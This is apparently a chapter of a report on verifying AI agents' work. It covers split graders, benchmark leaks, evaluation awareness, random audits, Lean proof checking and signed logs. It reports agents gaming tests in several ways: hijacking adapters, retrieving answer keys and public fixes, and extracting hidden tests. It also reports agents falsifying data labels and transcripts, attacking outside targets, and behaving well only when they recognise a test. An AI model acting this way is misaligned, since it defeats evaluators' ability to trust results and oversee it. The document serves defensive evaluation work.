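Most of the passes came from weak tests that the conversions had deliberately kept. For example, two image-rendering tasks accepted a single-pixel image because their similarity score did not require a full-sized one. Letting the attacker see the grading code more than doubled the number of such passes. The code revealed which requirements the tests failed to check, though it didn't give the attacker any answers.

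One of the conversion errors was a comment in the Oracle's code for the chess task that stated the expected answer. The reviewing agent had approved that conversion, and the attacker read the answer in the comment. Houlamy and colleagues say a careful human reader would have noticed both errors, and they recommend a careful human review for anyone who converts tasks without running an attack campaign.

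The attacker found no flaws in SplitBench itself, which is encouraging, but the test covered only part of the system. The team told the attacker not to escape the container or attack the network components, because its safeguards otherwise stopped it, and reviewed those parts separately. The attacker also made only one attempt per task at each level, so a more persistent agent might still find attacks.

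The team tried the same attacker on the original graders, but safeguards stopped 264 of the 360 attempts. Of the 96 that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files. Too few attempts finished to give a reliable success rate, but most of the 55 relied on planted files, altered test settings or control of the test program, all methods that split verification is meant to defeat.

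### Faked implementations

The three faked implementations show a limit of comparing values. The adapter has to load the agent's code to run it, and that code can then take over the adapter. In one task, the agent was supposed to make a software library reject certain values that contain line breaks. The attacker left the library unfixed and wrote code that replaced the adapter's function with one that reported a rejection whenever it found a line break.

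In another task, the agent had to add rolling statistics to a data library. The submitted code forwarded the tests' requests to a different library that already had rolling statistics. In the third task, the code wrote the adapter's entire report itself, which was possible because the right outcomes, such as an error or a blocked call, followed from the task description and the Oracle's code.

Split verification therefore protects a test best when the expected output is hard to produce without doing the work. If the expected output is simply "rejected", hiding it from the agent achieves little. Keeping the adapter's code private would make the adapter harder to take over, but the agent could still guess the output, so the test's author has to ask for stronger evidence.

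### Tasks and tests that do not fit

SplitBench's design excluded 14 of the 22 unconverted tasks, all from Terminal-Bench. Three require a running process, such as a server, and SplitBench carries over only files. Four set a speed target, which SplitBench cannot judge reliably because the submitted code controls the environment where speed would be measured. The other seven need special privileges or involve work that no fixed set of folders can capture. The remaining eight unconverted tasks failed for other reasons, such as their size or a reference solution that did not pass its own tests.

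Some converted tasks still rely on reports from the side that runs the submitted code. DeepSWE uses regression tests, sometimes thousands per task, to check that existing features still work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench accepts the original test program's report of the regression results, because rewriting every test would have been too much work. The Oracle still judges the new feature by the values it produces, so an agent cannot pass the task just by forging a report. But an agent could add the feature, break an existing one and forge the report to hide the damage.

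SplitBench also depends on its sandbox, so a container escape like the one in July 2026 would defeat it. Running each test in a small virtual machine would be safer, and the design allows for this. Even with a stronger sandbox, the split would still be needed, because if the grader takes its verdict from a log that the submitted code can write to, the code can forge a pass without leaving the sandbox.

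## Hidden answers, random challenges and tests the agent can recognise

SplitBench keeps the expected answers away from the submitted code, but it can't keep them off the internet or out of a model's training data. An agent doesn't need to tamper with a check if it has looked up the answers, remembers them from training, or can predict which cases the check will draw. It may also recognise when it is being tested and do honest work only then.

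### Answers recovered from outside

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Agents need internet access to attempt it, so evaluators can't prevent leaks by cutting the connection. The encoded answer key and the means of decoding it are both public. Rogero describes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark a question came from and then looked for the key. It recovered answers this way in two runs and tried and failed in sixteen others.

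Anthropic improved its cheating detector and corrected the published scores. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists 11 unintended solutions in a multi-agent run. When Anthropic removed the leaks and repeated those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. After the same correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 of 11 answers were still correct. The leaks barely changed the scores, but the older detector had missed some of them, and the newer one may have missed others.

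Leaks mattered far more on SWE-bench Pro, which consists of real bugs that already have public fixes. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8, in which an AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known fix. The auditor read the task and the full transcript of each run without knowing which runs had passed. In 57% of runs the agent found the official fix on the public web, and in 9% it extracted the fix from the project's history.

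Sometimes something in the environment led the agent to look for an existing fix. One task, from a related benchmark, concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the container had a later version of jq in which it no longer occurred. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution.

Cursor then repeated the evaluations with two controls. It removed the project's history before the agent started and restored it only for scoring. It also blocked network access, except to approved sites that supply software packages.

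| Model | SWE-bench Pro, before and after | SWE-bench Multilingual, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.2% → 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | fell by less than 1 point | 76.3% → 76.1% |

Even without looking up fixes, Claude Opus 4.8 could apparently pass about three quarters of the tasks it had passed by retrieving them. If 63% of its successes came from retrieved fixes, those successes contributed about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but the controls lowered the score by only 14 points. This estimate is rough because it compares separate runs, and some of the remaining passes may rely on fixes the model remembered from training.

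The size of the drop is also uncertain. Part of it could arise because blocking the web removes documentation that an honest programmer might consult. Jain adds that the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, so Cursor was not making its own product look good.

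An agent can also use its submissions to extract hidden tests. Rogero reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol putting exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden test suite.

### Remembered answers and fresh tests

Network controls can't stop a model from recalling answers it saw in training, so evaluators also write tests that are newer than its training data. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model had already seen those flaws, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that had not been publicly known, so it could not have recalled them from published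 reports.

Twenty tasks give only a coarse score, and the set will stop being fresh once later models train on public discussion of the flaws. An agent can also look up a newly published flaw unless the evaluators restrict its network access. Jain prefers tests built from private code. These stay secret for longer, but outsiders cannot inspect them for defects. Evaluators could also generate new test cases for every run, provided the agent cannot predict them.

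### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that shows how much a secret random choice can achieve. Suppose an agent receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that it claims is their product. Recomputing AB by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. Freivalds' test needs far fewer:

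1. The checker waits until the agent has submitted C.
2. It makes a list r of n numbers, choosing 0 or 1 for each by tossing a fair coin.
3. It multiplies B by r, and then A by the result, which gives A(Br).
4. It multiplies C by r and accepts C only if Cr equals A(Br).

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² steps, and the test does this three times, so it takes 3 million steps when n is 1,000. A correct C always passes, while a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2.

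To see why, let D = C − AB be the error. The test passes exactly when Dr = 0. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, dᵢⱼ, in row i and column j. Once every coin except the one for rⱼ has been tossed, row i of Dr is a fixed number plus dᵢⱼ × rⱼ, which has different values for rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1. At most one of these values is zero, so the test detects the error at least half the time.

With 20 independent rounds, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, about 6% of the work of recomputing the product.

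Now suppose the agent knows beforehand that r will be (1, 1). Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Knowing r, the agent adds an error D with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) and submits a C with rows (20, 21) and (43, 50).

The checker computes Br = (11, 15), then A(Br) = (41, 93). Cr is also (41, 93), so the wrong matrix passes. Multiplying by (1, 1) adds up each row, and the agent changed two entries in the same row without changing their sum. If the coins had given r = (1, 0), the checker would have compared (19, 43) with (20, 43) and rejected C. It would also have rejected C with r = (0, 1), but not with r = (0, 0). This error therefore passes for two of the four possible values of r.

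Repeating the check doesn't help if the agent knows all the lists before it submits C. For n = 1,000 and 20 known lists, each row of D has to satisfy only 20 equations in 1,000 unknowns, so many errors would pass every round. Once the agent has submitted C, the checker can safely publish r and let anyone repeat the calculation.

### Soundness

Freivalds' test is a simple case of what computer scientists call an interactive proof, an idea that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a claim is true. The procedure must satisfy two conditions:

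- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept it with probability greater than some small number ε, whatever strategy it uses.

For k rounds of Freivalds' test, ε is 1/2ᵏ. This value depends only on the verifier's coin tosses, whatever the prover's honesty or ability, so a more capable agent has no better chance of getting a wrong matrix accepted, as long as it cannot learn or influence the tosses before it submits C.

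A verifier can check a claim about something it cannot perceive. Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to them, and a prover claims the balls are different colours. The verifier puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are in fact identical, the prover can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row. But a prover that can see the coin toss will pass every time, even if the balls are identical.

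Later work extended interactive proofs far beyond such examples, but they still need a precisely stated claim, and "this software does what the customer wants" is too vague.

### Random tests of ordinary software

Freivalds' test detects a single wrong entry in a matrix product with a million entries at least half the time. Recomputing one randomly chosen entry would find that error only once in a million attempts on average. Freivalds' test does better because multiplying the matrix by the random vector r combines many entries, so even a single error changes the result for half of the possible choices of r.

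Most software has no such structure. If a function is wrong on a fraction f of its inputs, k random tests all miss the fault with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. If the date function from earlier is wrong on 1% of date pairs, 300 random pairs miss the fault about 5% of the time. If it is wrong on one pair in 10,000, they miss it 97% of the time. Keeping the tests secret doesn't make rare faults easier to find, so the developer has to choose some dates deliberately, such as those around leap days.

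Random tests work well against special-casing. A function that recognises twelve published dates will fail on nearly every other date. The developer should draw the random seed after the handoff and outside the agent's environment.

### Random audits

Some checks cost too much to run on all of an agent's work, for example when an expert has to read a long transcript. People can instead audit a random share p of the runs. Suppose that successful cheating gains the agent 1 compared with honest work, and that cheating in an audited run loses it 9. The expected gain from cheating is

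(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p.

Cheating stops paying when p rises above 10%. For a gain g and a loss L, the threshold is g / (g + L).

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The audit catches every cheat.** If it catches only half, the audit rate must exceed 20%.
- **The gain is the same on every task.** On a task that honest work can't pass, cheating may gain 3 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 25%.
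- **The loss affects later behaviour.** A contractor can lose a fee, but an agent may have no stake in what happens after its run. The loss then has to come through training, as a lower reward, and training against an audit can also teach a model to evade it.
- **The agent cannot tell which runs people will audit.**

The last assumption can fail even if the agent recognises only some audits. Suppose people audit 20% of runs, twice the threshold, and the agent recognises 60% of the audited runs in advance and behaves honestly in those. Suppose also that it never mistakes an unaudited run for an audited one. Of every 100 runs, 8 are audits it fails to recognise and 80 are unaudited. The audit rate among these 88 runs is 9.1%, which is below the 10% threshold, so the agent again gains by cheating.

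Audits help measure cheating even when they carry no penalty. If an agent cheats in 5% of its runs, a reliable review of 60 randomly chosen runs will find at least one case about 95% of the time. But an audit after the fact does not undo what the agent did, so it suits cases where people can repair the harm.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen provides the best-known human example of gaming a recognisable test. US regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test from signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure, then ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that about 482,000 cars in the United States had this "defeat device" and emitted up to 40 times the permitted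 amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

The cars were clean on the rollers, so nobody needed to tamper with the laboratory's instruments. The mistake was to assume the cars would be as clean on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them in ordinary traffic. One Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit.

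Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during tests. A model could learn to do this without anyone intending it, if training penalises misbehaviour only in situations the model can tell apart from real use.

### Models that recognise evaluations

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Apollo Research found low rates of deception in that model but could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason.

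The rates have since risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes Apollo's results from six test environments. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model performed about as well as the older one on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading, so he interprets similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened.

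Good scores are hard to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days for the work.

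A model that notices it is being tested may still behave as it would have otherwise. OpenAI therefore separates "metagaming", where a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", where it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. It suggests treating evaluations with metagaming much like evaluations whose answers the model saw in training. To find oversight gaming, OpenAI has another model read the tested model's written reasoning and judge from that text alone what caused the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this is not a causal test.

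Experiments that edit models' reasoning give some reason to doubt that written remarks about being evaluated matter much. The draft report *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff on open-weight models, in which adding or removing such remarks had little effect on what the models did. This could mean that awareness rarely changes behaviour, or that a model still recognises the test after someone deletes the remark. In the second case, counting remarks would underestimate awareness. OpenAI also found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning.

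Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But AISI notes that models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits in earlier incidents.

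### Realistic, unannounced and deployment-drawn tests

One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. According to Nolan, Anthropic took Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested as a reason to build more realistic scenarios. But more capable models also get better at spotting flaws in a simulation, and Astra correctly identified some inaccuracies in AISI's simulation.

To avoid invented scenarios, OpenAI started from 54,218 past tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the new model produce that turn again. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so nothing the tested model did affected a real system. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73.

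These tests were more realistic but imperfect. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs, the judge chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated runs, against 0.76% in the original traffic. Some of that difference may come from the models rather than the simulation, because several models produced the original traffic. Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's improvement, though unstated awareness could.

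Tests drawn from ordinary work also contain few unusual, high-stakes situations. Neither model received a level-4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Zero cases in 54,218 independent tasks would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in 18,000. An agent that misbehaves only when it has an unusual opportunity might never get that opportunity in routine coding tasks.

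Evaluators can also check real work without announcing it, as the West Virginia researchers did. If people choose which runs to audit after the work is finished, nothing in a run can reveal whether they will audit it. However, a failure that a simulation would have contained may do real harm before the auditors find it.

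## Formal proofs and the programs that check them

An agent gains nothing by recognising that a proof checker is testing it, because an invalid proof will fail even if the agent knows the theorem, the rules and the checker's source code in advance. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that there are so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer. The checking program, called the kernel, takes only the statement and the proof as input, so its result does not depend on who wrote them.

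Checking a formal proof requires no hidden data that could leak and, unlike Freivalds' test, no secret random choices. A copied proof still shows that the theorem is true, but not that the agent could have found the proof itself.

### What goes in and what comes out

The check takes a statement, a proof and a list of permitted axioms, which are assumptions that need no proof. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives about the smallest possible example in Lean, the proof language introduced earlier:

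```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The statement is `1 + 1 = 2`, and the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that anything equals itself. The kernel computes 1 + 1, checks that both sides are 2, and accepts the proof. It would reject the same proof for `1 + 1 = 3`.

Longer proofs apply rules to earlier results:

```
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h₁ : a = b) (h₂ : b = c) : a = c :=
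  Eq.trans h₁ h₂
```

Here h₁ and h₂ are the assumptions that a = b and b = c. The rule `Eq.trans` combines two equations if the right side of the first matches the left side of the second. The kernel confirms that both are b, works out that the result is a = c, and compares this with the statement being proved. The proof would fail if h₁ and h₂ were swapped. The kernel checks a proof with millions of steps in the same way.

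Authors rarely write out every step of a proof. Instead, they call tactics, which are programs that search for the steps and assemble the proof. A faulty tactic doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. Both the tactics and the author can therefore stay outside the trusted computing base.

The kernel accepts or rejects the proof, and Lean can also list the axioms that the proof relied on.

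### Proofs written by AI agents

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the work took 11 days and produced 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean. The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents reviewed one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them. One reviewer missed that a lemma was false, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. If no agent had caught the error, the team would have wasted time, but Lean's kernel would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma.

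Two months later the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* how the project found a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems and had to use a different argument.

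In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

People can trust such a result without reading its millions of lines, as long as someone runs the check. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls that his own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof. He refused to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. A clean build on a machine of that size takes almost six hours.

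### Settings that travel with the proof

In the theorem-proving task that Zheng and colleagues examined, the verifier rebuilt the whole project from scratch, yet an invalid proof received full marks. The submitted files contained a setting that switched off the kernel's check, and the rebuild applied it. The agent had also tried to edit saved build files, but that edit had no effect because it was not part of the submission and the verifier rebuilt the project without it. Zheng and colleagues argue that rejecting submissions with this particular setting would treat only a symptom. The evaluators need to decide what a submission may contain and what the verifier does with any settings in it.

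The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. For high-stakes cases it recommends a tool called comparator, which separates building the proof from judging it. Lean's *Comparator* documents the procedure:

1. Someone the user trusts writes a challenge file with the statement and a placeholder where the proof should be, and lists the permitted axioms.
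2. Comparator builds the challenge and the submission in a sandbox and exports both as data.
3. It checks that the theorem's statement, including every definition the statement uses, is the same in both.
4. It checks that the submitted proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported proof through the kernel, and through a second kernel if the user has asked for one.

A setting in the submission can affect the build in step 2, but the kernel in step 5 runs outside the sandbox and checks the proof again, so the invalid proof from the benchmark should fail at that step.

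The user still has to trust the sandbox, the challenge file and everything the challenge file imports. The user also must not have compiled the submission on the same machine beforehand, because the submission could have altered the challenge file.

### Extra axioms

A valid proof can be worthless if it assumes too much. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which is useful for work in progress, and treats the gap as an axiom. The editor can show blue ticks beside a theorem even if it depends on another theorem with such a gap. The axiom report lists every axiom a theorem uses, including those used by the theorems it depends on. Most Lean mathematics needs only three standard axioms, and the Fermat build fails if the final theorem uses any others. An extra axiom may be legitimate, such as one that stands in for a known result that is too hard to formalise, but Rute (2025)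 reckons that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a false proof a few lines long that earned the blue ticks. Lean can evaluate an expression by its logical rules or, for speed, by running compiled code, and for one operation on text the two methods gave different answers. A proof that used both could derive a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The proof's reliance on compiled code showed up in the axiom report as a fourth axiom, which brings the compiler into the trusted computing base. Lean's developers removed the mismatch within five days, but other operations could have similar faults. Comparator can't check proofs that rely on compiled code.

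### Bugs in the kernel

Kernels have bugs too, and AI tools are now good at finding them. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug in Lean's kernel that let hostile code get any theorem accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that the hostile code had to run in the same process as the kernel, so the bug did not affect comparator.

In a more serious case days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof used no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel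 failed to check one part of the proof. The old nanoda checked that part, but its own bug made it accept the invalid expression there. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report of their bug.

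The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says that this bug could be exploited even through comparator and urges users to keep the second kernel up to date. The second kernel also has to be independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and he thinks systems that store complete proofs for rechecking put too much into the kernel. He prefers Robin Milner's design from about 50 years ago, in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store the proof.

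De Moura, Lean's chief architect, considers stored proofs an advantage because a kernel can check them in its own process, away from the code that produced them. This separation matters more when the proof's author is an agent that may attack the checker, and Hulin's bug shows why. De Moura also reports that OpenAI later used a cybersecurity AI to search Lean's kernel and found further mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. This partly answers Paulson, although the mistakes were found by a deliberate search rather than through false proofs that someone had submitted.

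### Statements that do not say what people meant

A kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse, because an agent can prove it without proving the intended theorem.

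Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made such a mistake. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced exact equality with a subtraction, and Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The pair 3 and 3 then counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks in an online version of comparator. In a separate test of 999,998 even numbers, the pair gave the right sum for only one, 6. More kernels would not have caught the fault, but trying the statement on the number 20 exposed it at once.

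The length of the statement and its definitions determines how much people need to review, and the length of the proof hardly affects it. The Fermat statement is one line long. Comparator confirmed that the statement matched a reference file that imports only Mathlib, Lean's main community library, and Anthropic also derived Mathlib's version of the theorem from the statement. Errors in the agents' intermediate definitions therefore could not have weakened the final result.

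The classification of finite simple groups is harder to review because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it. If the definitions had left out a group, the statement would have been false and unprovable. But the proof does not rule out a definition that is too broad, since that would make the statement easier to prove.

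Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the claim readers care about. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the Lean code proves only a corollary.

The formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. An AI that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument's meaning to get the translation accepted. The theorem that Lean checked still holds, but the check doesn't establish that the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities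 of mathematical prose is harder in general than the halting problem, which no program can solve. So no program can translate every text faithfully, though people can still check a particular statement.

The main defence is to have someone other than the prover write and review the statement. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark for formal mathematics, fixes the statements itself and counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the submission. This defence is harder to apply when the task asks the agent to supply a definition. If a challenge asks whether a conjecture is true and leaves a blank for "true" or "false", an agent could fill the blank with the conjecture itself and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Lean's documentation therefore requires an additional reviewer, possibly a person, for every submission of this kind.

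### Which work can take this form

Formal proofs suit work whose goal people can state exactly, which includes much of mathematics and many properties of software. Lean's project timeline, for example, lists Microsoft's verification of cryptographic algorithms used in its products. For the date function, a developer could define the calendar in Lean and ask for a proof that the count is right for every pair of dates, so special-casing twelve test dates would not help.

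The specification still has to be strict enough. If it requires only that a sorting function's output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Bugs can also lie outside what a proof covers. According to kirancodes.me, automated testing of lean-zip, a file-compression program with proofs of correctness, found two such bugs. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that executes Lean programs. The other was a flaw in lean-zip's archive reader, for which nobody had written a specification.

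Proofs also need maintenance. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. Proofs about software could need similar repairs whenever the code or its specification changes, which can be every week.

Much of what people ask of agents has no exact specification. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a report useful or a web page easy to read. A proof also can't establish facts about the world, such as whether an agent sent an email or where it got its data. The proof of a verified program shows how the code behaves when it runs, but not that a particular machine ran it.

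## Signed records and attested hardware

Anyone who was not watching an agent needs a record to find out whether it ran the tests, and how far that record can be trusted depends on who wrote it.

### Two records of one test run

Suppose the agent repairing the date function ends its report with "Ran the test suite, 12 passed." It could have written that without running anything. The program that carries out the agent's commands could instead log the result itself: "14:02:07, test command run, exit code 0, 12 passed." (An exit code is the number a program returns when it stops, and 0 normally means success.) That line comes from a witness, provided that the agent can neither edit the log nor add lines to it.

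An agent can falsify its own transcript, as some did in the Hugging Face incident, so its account isn't independent evidence, however carefully someone reads it.

### Hash chains and signatures

A system can use a hash function to protect its log against later changes. The function turns data of any length into a short number called a digest, and the same data always gives the same digest. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find different data with the same digest. In a hash chain, each digest covers the new entry and the digest before it.

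A toy version fits on paper. Give every possible entry a number, start from a digest of 0, and compute

new digest = (7 × previous digest + entry number) mod 97,

where "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Entry | Number | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edited the date function | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Ran the tests, one failed | 31 | 18 |
| 3. Submitted the work | 45 | 74 |

Now suppose the agent changes the second entry to "Ran the tests, all passed", which has the number 30. The second digest becomes 17 and the third becomes 67. An auditor who noted the 74 will see that something in the log has changed.

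If nobody noted the original final digest, the chain gives no protection, because the agent can rewrite the second entry, recompute the later digests and leave a consistent log that ends in 67. The latest digest therefore has to go to someone outside the agent's reach, preferably after every entry, since the agent can still rewrite any entries added since a digest was last sent.

The agent could also defeat the toy function by changing the second entry and then replacing the third with one numbered 52, which would make the log end in 74 again. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, and there is no known shortcut for finding such a replacement.

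A digital signature lets a reader check who issued a digest:

1. The recorder generates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. It computes the digest of an entry, and from the digest and the private key it computes the signature.
3. A reader recomputes the digest from the log and checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has altered a single character of the entry, the check fails.

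The agent must not be able to read the private key or get the recorder to sign text of its choice. Signing each entry separately doesn't reveal deletions. If an agent deletes the second of three entries, the other two signatures are still valid. If the recorder signs the chained digests instead, a deletion in the middle can be detected, but entries cut from the end still go unnoticed unless someone outside knows how long the log was.

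### Public logs and software builds

A transparency log makes the latest digest public so that many people hold it. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The operator hashes the entries, then hashes the digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains. To show that a four-entry log contains entry 3, the operator supplies the digest of entry 4 and the combined digest of entries 1 and 2, and the reader recomputes the root. The same proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 20 digests. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it.

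A dishonest operator could show different roots to different people, so independent observers need to compare the roots they receive. They can then detect a change to an old entry, but not an entry that was false when the operator added it.

Software suppliers have a related problem. A company's build system turns source code into a finished package, and customers want to know that the package came from the published source. The record of how a package was built is called its provenance. SLSA, a security standard for the software supply chain, grades this record, and SLSA's *Build* describes the levels:

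- **Level 1.** Provenance exists, but is trivial to forge.
- **Level 2.** A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, which prevents tampering after the build. Forging it takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy.
- **Level 3.** The platform also keeps the signing key away from the build steps and stops one build from influencing another.

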